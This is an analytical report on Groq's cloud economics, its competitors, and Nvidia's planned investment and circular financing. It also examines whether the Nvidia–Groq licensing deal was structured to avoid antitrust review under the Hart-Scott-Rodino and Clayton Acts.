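annual revenue = price per token × tokens per second at full load × seconds in a year × utilisation

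Utilisation here means the share of its possible output that the company sells. Demand varies over the day, and a provider that promises fast answers needs spare machines for busy periods, so utilisation is always well below 100%.

Most of the costs stay the same whether or not customers turn up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, models a large US data centre full of GB200 racks and arrives at $8.5 million a year per megawatt, including the cost of capital. Electricity is a small part of this. Epoch assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and another 14% for cooling and other overheads:

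1,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590,000

That is 7% of the total. The hardware costs far more, and how much depends on how long it stays useful. Epoch's total rises to about $13 million if the machines last three years and falls to $7 million if they last seven. JLL says tenants replace their equipment roughly every five years. An old GPU may still work after that, but its owner has to match the prices of competitors whose newer machines produce more tokens from the same power.

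### How busy do the machines have to be?

Take GPT OSS 120B at Groq's list prices, $0.15 per million tokens in and $0.60 out. If customers send five tokens for every one they get back, as in the earlier example of summarising a report, Groq earns $1.35 for each million tokens of output. To cover Epoch's $8.5 million, one megawatt has to produce:

$8.5 million ÷ $1.35 per million = 6.3 trillion output tokens a year

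That is about 200,000 tokens a second, day and night. Bernstein's figures imply about six racks, or 427 GPUs, per megawatt, so each GPU has to average around 470 tokens a second. Groq serves this model to a single user at close to that speed, and a GPU can serve many users at once. If the GPUs are busy only half the time, each has to generate 940 tokens a second while it is working.

LPX racks need a much higher token price to break even. Nvidia put a whole rack's output at 11,000 tokens a second with the smaller Gemma 4 31B. It doesn't appear to have published the price of a rack. If six racks fit into a megawatt and cost as much to own and run as a megawatt of GPUs, they can produce at most about 2.1 trillion tokens a year. Even with no idle time, they would have to earn about $4.10 per million output tokens to break even, including any income from input tokens.

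| Utilisation | Output each GPU needs while working, at $1.35 per million | Price needed per million output tokens on LPX racks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 470 tokens per second | $4.10 |
| 75% | 620 | $5.50 |
| 50% | 940 | $8.20 |
| 25% | 1,870 | $16.40 |

GPUs should be able to reach the speeds in the table with a model like this, so they can sell cheap tokens at a profit. LPX racks can pay for themselves only if customers will pay several times more for fast answers. Nvidia assumes they will, and its revenue projections use prices of $3 and $6 per million tokens for ordinary paid service, and $45 and $150 for the top tiers. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that an Nvidia executive tied the $45 price to a trillion-parameter model that gives each user 500 tokens a second. Groq already offers GPT OSS 120B, a much smaller model, at about that speed for $0.60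 per million tokens. It has yet to show that many customers will pay the higher prices.

Because the costs are mostly fixed, small changes in demand greatly affect profit. A megawatt that breaks even at 50% utilisation makes about $4 million a year at 75% and loses about $4 million at 25%.

Groq's costs are probably higher than those in Epoch's model, which describes one of the largest cloud companies running its own building. Groq pays rent, buys fewer machines and has to offer investors a higher return. It also earns less than its list prices from some customers. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, notes that Groq takes 50% off for work that can wait and halves the price of input that a customer sends repeatedly. The first discount makes sense even at a low margin, because it fills machines that would otherwise be idle.

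### How much demand does Groq have?

Groq had more than two million developers in September 2025, five million in June 2026 and six million in August. It hasn't said how many of them pay. If revenue was still about $100 million a year, that would be around $17 per developer. This suggests that most developers probably spend little or nothing and a much smaller number of companies provide most of the revenue. Groq says its customers include Fortune 500 companies and thousands of AI startups, but it doesn't give their share of sales.

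The number of tokens is more useful, and Groq reported "trillions" a week in both June and August. At GPT OSS 120B prices, with the same five-to-one mix of input and output, a trillion tokens bring in $225,000. Groq would have to sell about 8.5 trillion tokens a week to earn $100 million a year, which fits its description. To earn the $1.7 billion that 200 megawatts would cost at Epoch's rate, it would have to sell about 145 trillion a week at the same prices.

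Its present capacity doesn't seem to earn much either. Revenue of $100 million from 54 megawatts is about $1.9 million per megawatt, roughly JLL's average rent for the same space. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Groq because the revenue figure is older than the capacity figure and a partner may own the machines in Saudi Arabia. Still, it suggests that Groq needs better-paying work as well as more machines.

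Renting out whole clusters could provide that, and the Nvidia clusters Groq planned in August are for training as well as inference, though two months earlier it had complained that most AI clouds "are built for training". A customer who rents a cluster for two years pays for it even when it is idle, and the contract can help Groq borrow. SemiAnalysis says that large amounts of computing available at short notice sell for up to $50 million per megawatt a year. That is the top of the market, and Groq's small, scattered sites won't get that price. But computing is scarce enough that even a much lower price could be well above Epoch's $8.5 million.

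### Who is Groq competing with?

Cerebras, the closest rival in fast inference, designs its own chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and sells tokens generated on them. Hart reports that Cerebras's cloud revenue grew 281% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that in September it announced a 165-megawatt data centre in Finland. That site would be three times the size of Groq's whole network in August.

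Cerebras charges more than Groq for the same model. Hart lists Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at $0.85 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens on Cerebras, against $0.59 and $0.79 on Groq. At those prices, the earlier summary, with 2,000 tokens in and 400 out, would cost 46% more on Cerebras, though Groq's enterprise customers may have negotiated a different price. Cerebras also runs a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Groq offers only models with published weights. Davis said in August that Groq would focus on "the most important model makers", which suggests Groq wants contracts like Cerebras's with OpenAI.

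The clearest comparison is TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips and also raised $350 million, in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.55 billion. TensorWave had 8,192 GPUs running in one of its clusters and had secured more than two gigawatts of future data-centre capacity, ten times Groq's target. If that valuation includes the new money, TensorWave's investors got about 23% of the company, while Groq's got 10% for the same amount. Groq's large base of developers and its own technology could justify some of the difference, but Groq's own executive chairman led its round, whereas TensorWave negotiated its price with AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Magnetar.

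| Company | What it mainly sells | Chips | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Tokens, with Nvidia clusters planned | LPUs, Nvidia GPUs planned | 54 megawatts, about $100 million in reported revenue |
| Cerebras | Tokens and its own systems | Its own | Cloud revenue up 281% in a year |
| CoreWeave | GPU clusters | Nvidia | $5.05–5.15 billion in sales forecast for 2025 |
| TensorWave | GPU clusters | AMD | $1.55 billion valuation, more than 2 gigawatts secured |

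Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to many of the same open models as Groq. Fireworks runs some of its service on TensorWave's machines, so it can compete with Groq in selling tokens without building data centres. If a new chip makes tokens cheaper, a company that rents machines can switch to it when its contract ends, while one that owns them is left with the old machines.

CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was about 50 times Groq's. JLL counts $56 billion of contracts between CoreWeave and large technology companies. If Groq starts renting out Nvidia clusters, it will be a very small competitor offering much the same hardware.

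### What can Groq offer that other clouds can't?

Groq points to its engineers' experience. In June it said it believed it had the only engineers in the world who had run LPUs at scale, and by 24 August it was stating this as fact.

Groq's operating experience gives it some advantage. It has run LPUs for paying customers since 2024, and has had to learn how to load new models quickly, spread requests over several continents and deal with failed chips. A company that buys its first LPX rack in 2026 will have to learn at least some of this. But most of the engineers who designed the chips now work for Nvidia, and Groq's remaining staff will have to learn to run LPUs alongside GPUs. Nebius was due to get LPX racks before Groq, so the advantage may not last long.

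Groq's customers could also leave as easily as they joined, because its service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as Hart points out. CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026) suggests that Groq could set itself apart with extra services such as managed databases, and notes that CoreWeave has already expanded in this direction. Customers who keep their data with a provider have more reason to stay.

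### Will inference need 15 to 20 times as much computing as training?

Groq gave no source or date for this estimate, which it made in June, and did not say whether it applied to one model or the whole industry.

For one popular model, the figure is plausible. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because it involves working out how to adjust the model as well as making a prediction. Inference therefore takes 15 times as much arithmetic as training once the model has processed 45 times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model like that would have to process about 675 trillion. At 8.5 trillion tokens a week, Groq would need about a year and a half to process that many, even if all its traffic went to that model. A model that many providers run could reach the total much sooner.

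A fifteen-to-one ratio of inference to training is much harder to believe for the industry as a whole, because developers keep training new models. JLL estimates that training took up 14% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2025 and inference 9%. It expects inference to overtake training in 2027 and reach 37% by 2030, against 13% for training, which is a ratio of less than three to one. JLL forecasts 200 gigawatts of total capacity in 2030, of which training would use 26. Fifteen times as much inference would need 390 gigawatts, nearly twice that total.

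JLL could be too cautious, and it warns that its forecast depends on applications that don't yet exist at scale. Groq's figure may also refer to a time well after 2030. Nvidia uses a similar number when it says AI agents consume up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications, but that compares two kinds of inference, so it doesn't support Groq's claim about training.

Groq doesn't need a ratio anywhere near 15 to fill 200 megawatts, which would be less than 0.3% of the inference capacity JLL expects in 2030. Who gets the work matters more. JLL expects the largest cloud companies to handle most inference at first, with 80% of it in fewer than 50 clusters, and demand to spread to regional sites between 2027 and 2032. That shift would suit Groq, which has 13 small data centres on several continents, if it can afford to keep them running until then.

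## Why would Nvidia invest in Groq after licensing its technology?

Neither company has explained why Nvidia planned to invest. The most likely reason is that Nvidia regularly invests in companies that buy its chips, and Groq was about to become one. Nvidia may also want people with LPU experience to run its new racks, and it has some reasons to want Groq to survive. The investment is far too small to affect Nvidia's sales or profits, but it could help Groq raise money elsewhere.

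### How were the two companies connected by August 2026?

| Nvidia's role | What it involves | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee | Nvidia uses Groq's LPU technology | In force, with about $1 billion still to pay |
| Supplier | Groq gets LPX racks and GPUs | Planned, with no order size published |
| Certifier | Nvidia approves Groq as an Nvidia Cloud Partner | In force |
| Shareholder | Nvidia buys part of the August round | Planned, with no amount published |

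As a supplier, Nvidia gains from charging Groq high prices, but as a shareholder it wants Groq's costs to be low. With a small stake, its interest as a supplier is much stronger. If Nvidia put in $100 million (an invented figure) and owned 2.9% of Groq, every extra dollar it charged Groq would cost it about three cents as a shareholder.

### What does it mean to be an Nvidia Cloud Partner?

Groq joined the programme in August and was already calling itself a partner when it announced the round on the 17th. In an undated notice, Groq said it is now certified to design, install and run Nvidia systems to Nvidia's operating standards and "reference architecture", a standard plan for how the chips, networks and software fit together. According to Groq, a company needs its own assets and staff, and experience of running large systems, to qualify for the programme. Groq did not give a minimum size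 or describe any tests.

Groq wrote that certification "clears the path" to installing Nvidia's latest inference hardware in its existing data centres. It did not mention a discount, a loan or a guaranteed supply of chips. The main benefit may be to reassure customers who want to rent a large Nvidia cluster from a company known for a different kind of chip.

The notice calls the certification "independent confirmation" of the quality of Groq's service, which overstates Nvidia's independence. Nvidia wants to sell hardware to Groq and planned to buy Groq's shares. Groq also wrote about bringing Nvidia computing online "in the future", so Nvidia can't have based its approval on how well Groq runs Nvidia machines for GroqCloud's customers.

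In the notice, Groq also referred to Nvidia's "participation in our recent Series A", without the word "planned". This is weak evidence that Nvidia had paid, because the notice dates from the same month as the funding announcement and is about something else, so Groq may have shortened the phrase.

### What could Nvidia gain?

| Possible motive | Has either company stated it? |
|---|---|
| A buyer for Nvidia's hardware | For AI clouds in general, but not for Groq |
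| A showcase for LPX racks | Partly, in an Nvidia director's praise for Groq |
| Keeping its licensor in business | No |
| Profit on the shares | No |

The evidence is strongest for the first motive. Groq wants the new money for clusters of Nvidia machines, so at least some of it should go to Nvidia. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, published later that month, says the company helps such customers because many AI clouds and model makers are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Nvidia helps some of them secure buildings and power. It also sells hardware to leading AI clouds under agreements that may later give it a share of what their customers pay.

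Groq fits that description well because its planned expansion would cost far more than it has raised. But Nvidia did not name Groq in the commentary, and neither company has announced a revenue-sharing agreement between them.

Nvidia also has a reason to want more small customers. The largest cloud companies and similar buyers provided 55% of its data-centre revenue in the three months to 26 July, and some of them, such as Google, design their own AI chips. Groq used to compete with Nvidia by designing its own chips too, but it would become a customer if it filled its data centres with Nvidia hardware.

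The showcase motive has some support too. When Groq announced its plan to install LPX racks, it quoted Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, who praised Groq's "deep expertise operating LPUs" and said its cloud would bring the new hardware to developers. Nvidia needs examples of the LPX working for paying customers. However, Nvidia promoted Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt the LPX. If Nvidia had invested in Groq mainly to show off the new racks, Groq would probably have gotten them first.

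One plausible motive is to keep Groq in business, though this is only an inference. Nvidia has described the December deal as a licence, not a purchase of the company. That description would be harder to defend if Groq collapsed within a year, especially with the Justice Department looking into the deal. But buying shares in Groq also makes Groq look less independent, so the investment could equally hurt Nvidia's case.

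Nvidia could probably keep using the technology if Groq failed, because US bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee go on using patented technology after the owner fails. But Groq's creditors could sell the patents, perhaps to one of Nvidia's competitors. Groq can already license its technology to those competitors, but it may be less inclined to if it relies on Nvidia for both hardware and money. There is no public evidence that either consideration influenced Nvidia.

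Profit is the least convincing of the four as a main motive because the amounts are so small. At the $8 billion valuation that Groq's chairman has been seeking, a $100 million stake bought in August would be worth about $230 million. The $130 million gain would be 0.2% of the $65.3 billion profit Nvidia reported for the three months to 25 October.

### What is circular financing?

Critics use the term for deals in which a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in Groq, and Groq spends all of it on Nvidia machines with a useful life of five years. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so the two companies would report roughly the following:

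| Step | Nvidia's accounts | Groq's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | $100 million less cash, $100 million more investments | $100 million more cash, matched by $100 million more in owners' equity |
| Groq buys the machines | $100 million of revenue and $75 million of gross profit | $100 million less cash, $100 million more equipment |
| Groq uses the machines | No further revenue from the sale | $20 million of expense a year, set against what the machines earn |

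Nvidia gets its $100 million back, so in effect it has exchanged machines that cost $25 million to make for shares priced at $100 million. Groq gets the machines without borrowing, but its earlier owners hold a smaller share of the company.

This can be a good deal for both companies. Groq receives the machines, and if it rents them out profitably, Nvidia's shares in Groq may become more valuable. The investment itself does not count as revenue for either company.

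If Groq can't find enough customers, Nvidia would have to write down its Groq shares, possibly to nothing, while the $100 million of revenue stayed in its earlier accounts. Nvidia's report for the quarter to July shows that it records such losses under "other income", separately from operating profit. It also excludes gains and losses on shares from the adjusted profit figures it gives investors. Adjusted profit could therefore include the $75 million from the sale but not the $100 million lost on the shares.

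Nvidia values private shares at what it paid, less any permanent loss, and adjusts that value when a comparable transaction shows a new price. If outside investors bought into Groq at a higher price, Nvidia could report a gain without selling anything.

The share price also matters because, under US accounting rules, a supplier that overpays for a customer's shares generally has to treat the excess as a discount and subtract it from revenue. Whether Nvidia overpaid could come into question because Groq's own chairman led the round that set the price.

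Real deals are harder to trace than this example. Groq is working with Dell on its LPX racks, and Nvidia counts computer makers that buy its products as direct customers, so it might record a purchase by Groq as a sale to Dell. Groq could also use Nvidia's money for rent and salaries, and buy the machines with money from Disruptive. The economic question is whether Groq buys more from Nvidia than it would have without the investment.

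### How much has Nvidia invested?

Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year, which ended on 25 January 2026. In its annual report, Nvidia said the investments were mainly to support young startups, including AI developers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher total for the same year, but that total isn't a good measure of investments in customers. It includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, which for Nvidia include bonds as well as shares. The $13 billion that Nvidia paid Groq for the licence and staff probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

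Nvidia then added more to its private shareholdings in the three months to 26 April than it had put into private companies and funds in the whole previous year. It bought $58.1 billion of shares in public and private companies in the nine months to 25 October, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) puts the total value of its holdings at $109.7 billion.

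| Period or date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 25 January 2026 | $17.5 billion | Money put into private companies and funds |
| Three months to 26 April 2026 | $17.9 billion | Net additions to private shareholdings |
| 26 April 2026 | $27 billion | Further investments promised |
| Three months to 26 July 2026 | $13.1 billion | Net additions to private shareholdings |
| 26 July 2026 | $25 billion | Further investments promised |
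| Nine months to 25 October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Purchases of shares, public and private |
| 25 October 2026 | $109.7 billion | Value of holdings: $44.2 billion public, $65.5 billion private |

These figures can't be added together, because some cover the same purchases and others are promises or market values. The promised investments also depend on conditions the companies may not meet.

Nvidia supports its customers in other ways too. Its future commitments to AI clouds were $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. By October it had also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, which it would have to pay if they didn't.

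Most of that total is a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data-centre site in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the buildings there, which will contain only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips installed at the site. The guarantee takes effect in stages, starting in the financial year that ends in January 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia pays nothing upfront, but the guarantee raises the same question as buying a customer's shares, because it helps the customer afford Nvidia's products.

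### Is Nvidia creating its own demand?

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Fortune that a cynic could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". More specifically, he worried that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies would lose value at the same time. Kisner also thought Nvidia could afford the investments, and noted that stock market investors had rewarded it for them.

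Nvidia doesn't appear to have answered the charge of circular financing directly. It says its sales to AI clouds and enterprises are growing because of demand from the people and companies that ultimately use the computing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that the company looks "very deeply" at a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance its data centre. According to Osmonbekov, Kress also wants to support suppliers, who need capital to expand production. Investing in a supplier can let Nvidia make more chips, but it doesn't create a customer for them.

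Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. In the nine months to 25 October, the company spent $58.1 billion on shares, equal to about 20% of its $293.6 billion revenue. Compared with a year earlier, spending on shares rose by $53 billion and revenue by $146 billion. Even if all the extra investment had come straight back as chip orders, it would explain only a little over a third of the revenue growth.

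That calculation probably overstates the effect in one respect, because some of the money went to suppliers and financiers, or to companies that haven't spent it yet. It probably also leaves out some of the effect, because a customer can borrow against the money it receives from shareholders. If it borrows $2.70 for each dollar Nvidia invests, as in the earlier example of how Groq might finance its expansion, $100 million from Nvidia could support an order of $370 million.

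Critics are right that Nvidia has tied more of its own money to its customers' success, so a slump would hurt it more. The figures don't support the stronger claim that most of its sales are paid for with money it invested in its customers. Those investments could still account for a substantial part of its growth, but outsiders can't work out how much without knowing what each company spent the money on.

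The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began examining Nvidia's accounting in November 2026, but no report has connected the inquiry to circular financing. According to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026), press reports on the inquiry pointed to a change in how Nvidia discloses its sales by country. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes the inquiry as at an early stage, and it may end without charges.

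### How much can a share of $350 million matter?

The money involved hardly matters to Nvidia. The entire $350 million round equals less than seven hours of Nvidia's revenue, which averaged about $53 million an hour in the three months to 25 October. The round also equals 0.6% of what Nvidia spent on shares in nine months, and Nvidia would supply only part of it. The $3.7 billion of hardware that Groq might need to reach its target would be about 3% of Nvidia's sales in one quarter.

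The investment could matter much more to Groq. At $25 million per megawatt, $100 million would pay for the hardware for four megawatts of new capacity, or about 15 if Groq could borrow another $270 million. New shareholders and lenders may also take Nvidia's participation as a sign that Groq will get the chips it needs, although neither company has announced a supply guarantee.

A guarantee from Nvidia would be worth more to Groq's lenders and landlords than a small Nvidia shareholding. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data-centre rent for other AI clouds in return for warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Groq hasn't announced such a guarantee.

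## Was the licensing deal built to avoid antitrust review?

The Justice Department is investigating whether it was, and hasn't announced a conclusion. As written, the deal probably didn't have to be reported, because US antitrust officials don't normally treat a non-exclusive licence as a purchase. But they can ignore the form of a deal if the companies chose it to avoid review, so the outcome depends largely on why Nvidia and Groq chose a licence. If the government wins, the most likely result is a fine that would be very small for a company of Nvidia's size.

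### Which deals do companies have to report?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies report large acquisitions before completing them. According to the U.S. Code, both sides must file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both police mergers, and then wait 30 days. If either agency asks for more documents in that time, the wait can last until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. During the wait, either agency can ask a court to stop the deal.

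The Act covers purchases of voting securities (mainly shares that carry a vote for directors) and of assets. Officials adjust its size limits each year in line with gross national product. The 2025 limits, which applied when Nvidia and Groq made their deal, appear in Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees* (2026):

- Up to $126.4 million, companies don't have to report.
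- Between $126.4 million and $505.8 million, it depends on how large the companies are.
- Above $505.8 million, they have to report whatever their size, unless an exemption applies.

The $17 billion Groq deal was more than 30 times the upper limit, so its size can't have kept it out of review. Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, so the remaining question is whether it bought assets.

Premerger antitrust filings are confidential by law, so outsiders can't look up whether Nvidia and Groq made one. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (May 2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, concluded that they apparently had not. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, which relays a Bloomberg report, also says there was no filing.

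### When does a licence count as a purchase?

The FTC treats an exclusive patent licence much like the sale of an asset. In a rule for the drug industry, published in the Federal Register (2013), the FTC explained that only the company receiving such a licence can use the patent commercially, which excludes even the patent's owner. All 66 exclusive patent licences that companies had reported in the previous five years were for drugs, but the FTC said exclusive licences in other industries might need reporting too.

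A non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep using the technology, and FTC staff don't regard it as a purchase. In an exchange published by the FTC (2009), a drug company's lawyer stated that position and a staff member replied "Agree." The contract in that case called the licence exclusive, but the owner had kept the right to manufacture. Staff accepted that no report was necessary and that the company could leave the licence out when calculating the size of the deal. By that method, Nvidia's licence would count as zero.

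Hiring doesn't obviously count either, because a company doesn't own its employees. So each half of the Groq deal, taken separately, seems to fall outside the Act.

Neither FTC document quite fits the Groq deal, though, because neither addresses a licence that comes with nearly all the engineers who understand the technology. Staff advice also doesn't bind the commission, and the 2013 rule includes a note that it doesn't limit the "much broader definition of an asset" that applies elsewhere in antitrust law.

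### What if the companies chose the form to avoid filing?

Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), requires officials to disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act, and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. FTC staff have written that the commission must then look at the transaction as a whole.

Companies often have several lawful ways to arrange a deal, and choosing one that needs no report doesn't prove a bad motive. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*, the FTC looks for "reasons other than avoidance" for the deal's structure.

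Nvidia may have had reasons other than antitrust for not buying the whole company. GroqCloud competes with cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia may not have wanted to annoy them. It also may not have wanted Groq's data-centre leases or Saudi commitments.

The non-exclusive licence is harder to explain. Nvidia could have bought the LPU patents and designs and given Groq a licence to keep using them. Groq would still have had its cloud, and Nvidia's competitors could not have licensed the same technology. But the companies would have had to report an asset purchase. Groq's owners may have insisted on keeping the technology so that they could license it again, but neither company has said so.

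The need for speed would be a poor defence of the deal's structure. Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX on 16 March 2026, less than twelve weeks after the deal, and a long review could have kept Groq's engineers from joining Nvidia until after that date. But the waiting period exists to keep companies apart while officials review a deal, so saying that Nvidia wanted to skip it comes close to admitting that the deal was built to avoid review.

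### Can a deal be illegal if it needed no filing?

Yes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, bans a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's shares or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The ban applies to deals of any size. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act leaves the agencies free to bring such a case at any time, even if they did nothing when the deal went through.

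| | Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | Section 7 of the Clayton Act |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the companies have to report the deal first? | May the deal substantially reduce competition? |
| Smallest deal covered in 2025 | Just over $126.4 million | No minimum |
| Does the reason for the structure matter? | Yes, under Rule 801.90 | The government doesn't have to prove a motive |
| Main penalty or remedy | A fine for each day of violation | A court order, which can undo the deal |

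The government could therefore lose on the filing and still win under section 7, or the reverse. But both claims require an acquisition of shares or assets, and Nvidia can argue that a licence which left Groq free to use its own technology isn't one. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) presents the lack of any change in control of Groq as the main obstacle. That is somewhat too favourable to Nvidia, because buying "any part of the assets" can violate section 7 even if control of the seller doesn't change.

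### What have officials done so far?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on 16 January 2026 that the commission would look into acquihires, deals in which a large company hires a startup's key people instead of buying the startup. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden cited the announcement in a letter of 4 February (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They urged both agencies to examine the Groq deal and two others, and to "block or reverse" any that broke the law.

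Warren and Blumenthal then wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 19 March. The main questions in that letter, which Senator Warren's office also released, were:

- Why did Nvidia license the technology and hire the staff instead of buying Groq, and was it trying to avoid antitrust scrutiny?
- What were the terms, and what percentage of Groq's workforce was moving?
- Who would own the LPU designs, and could other companies still license them?

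The senators asked for answers by 3 April. Nvidia's annual report had already given the price, and Groq had announced that the licence was non-exclusive. The important question was about motive, and no answer from Nvidia seems to be public. The Next Web's September article mentions the senators' questions but no reply.

The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, made the Justice Department's inquiry public on 9 September. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department began the inquiry soon after the December announcement and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

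Bloomberg reported, according to Techzine, that the department has been investigating Nvidia for possible antitrust violations since 2024 and added the Groq questions to that investigation earlier in 2026. This differs slightly from the other account, but both can be true if officials first asked about Groq around the new year and later added the matter to the existing case. If Bloomberg is right, the department may be looking at the Groq deal alongside Nvidia's other conduct, not just as a missed filing.

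Neither the department nor Nvidia appears to have announced anything further about the inquiry by 6 December. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, faced Huang at a committee hearing on export controls on 3 December. The summary in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, mentions questions about smuggled chips, a Singapore customer and Huang's personal relationships, but none about Groq.

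### The case that it was a merger in disguise

Groq was designing chips to compete with Nvidia's, but it now plans to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. It lost most of its staff, including most of its chip designers, to Nvidia. The senators argued that this loss makes the licence much less useful to anybody else, since Groq will struggle to keep improving the technology, and their argument seems right.

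Groq's shareholders were also due a payment for each share, much as they would be in a takeover. In an ordinary licensing deal, the company that owns the technology keeps the fee and carries on with its business.

The senators' letter gives one concrete example of a customer losing an option. OpenAI had reportedly considered using Groq's chips for some of its inference, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. Four days after the letter, Senator Warren's office published a press release, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026), in which the senators said OpenAI bought more from Nvidia "as a result". In the letter, they had said only that the purchase came afterward. OpenAI also runs a fast version of one of its models on Cerebras's chips, so Nvidia can't have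 been its only remaining option. Still, if the talks ended because of the deal, that is the kind of harm section 7 addresses.

Nvidia has made similar deals with other startups. In September 2025 it paid more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a networking-chip startup, and hire its chief executive. It later paid Poolside, an AI startup, $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web. The publication argues that this pattern makes it harder to treat each deal as a separate business decision.

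The pattern is weaker evidence than the loss of staff or the payments to shareholders, since a company may repeat an arrangement simply because it works.

### The case that it was not

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that Groq's story shows the American system "working as designed to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". The Next Web pointed out that this statement defends the result but doesn't explain why the companies chose the structure.

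The stronger arguments for Nvidia are that Groq still exists, owns its technology and can license it to Nvidia's competitors. Groq also raised $1 billion in 2026. Other startups fared worse after similar deals. In July 2025, for example, Google hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf, and another company bought the rest of the business that month.

Groq was also a very small competitor. Its reported revenue of about $100 million a year equals roughly two hours of Nvidia's current sales, and its second-generation chip was late. Groq might have become a large Nvidia customer even without the deal, since Jonathan Ross was already trying to buy Nvidia chips. A section 7 case would have to rest on Groq's potential as a competitor.

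The price can support either side. Nvidia paid about 170 times Groq's annual revenue, which could mean that it feared what a competitor could do with the LPU. It could equally mean that Nvidia expected to sell far more LPUs than Groq would, and the LPX did reach full production eight months after the deal. Nvidia's internal documents from December 2025 would be much better evidence than the price.

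Groq's survival is good evidence that Nvidia did not buy the whole company. It is weaker evidence that Nvidia did not buy the chip business, because the surviving company is a cloud business. In chip design, where the two companies competed most directly, the deal had much the same effect as a merger, though it is less certain whether the law treats it as one.

### Does Nvidia's accounting settle it?

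The licensing deal was not built to avoid antitrust review, though the government could use Nvidia's accounting as evidence. The $14.4 billion of goodwill shows that Nvidia accounted for the licence and the team as a business, but the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers only acquisitions of voting securities or assets.

If the licence counts as an asset, the deal was large enough to report even without the goodwill. Nvidia valued the technology alone at $2.5 billion, about five times the deal value above which companies had to report in 2025 regardless of their own size. If the licence doesn't count, the goodwill would be hard to count in its place, because it mostly reflects the workforce and future development, neither of which Groq owned in a way that it could sell.

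The accounts are more useful under Rule 801.90, where officials look at the substance of the whole deal, because they make it harder for Nvidia to describe the licence and the hiring as unrelated decisions. But they are weak evidence of motive, since accounting rules would have required the same treatment whatever Nvidia's reasons were.

### Does the August investment change anything?

Nvidia's planned investment almost certainly needs no filing of its own. Groq is now an LLC, and the FTC noted in its 2013 rule that buying an interest in a business that isn't a corporation is reportable only if it gives the buyer control. The August investors together were buying just 10% of Groq.

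Even if Groq were still a corporation, Nvidia would have to invest more than $133.9 million, the 2026 minimum and 38% of the round, before the Act could require a filing. The Act also exempts stakes of up to 10% bought "solely for the purpose of investment", though officials might doubt that Nvidia qualifies, since it is also Groq's supplier and licensee.

Nvidia's investment matters more to the argument about the December deal. The government can use it to argue that Groq depends on Nvidia, which would supply its hardware, certify its data centres and own some of its shares. Nvidia can cite the investment as evidence that Groq is a separate company with a value of its own, because Nvidia would not need to buy shares in a company it already owned.

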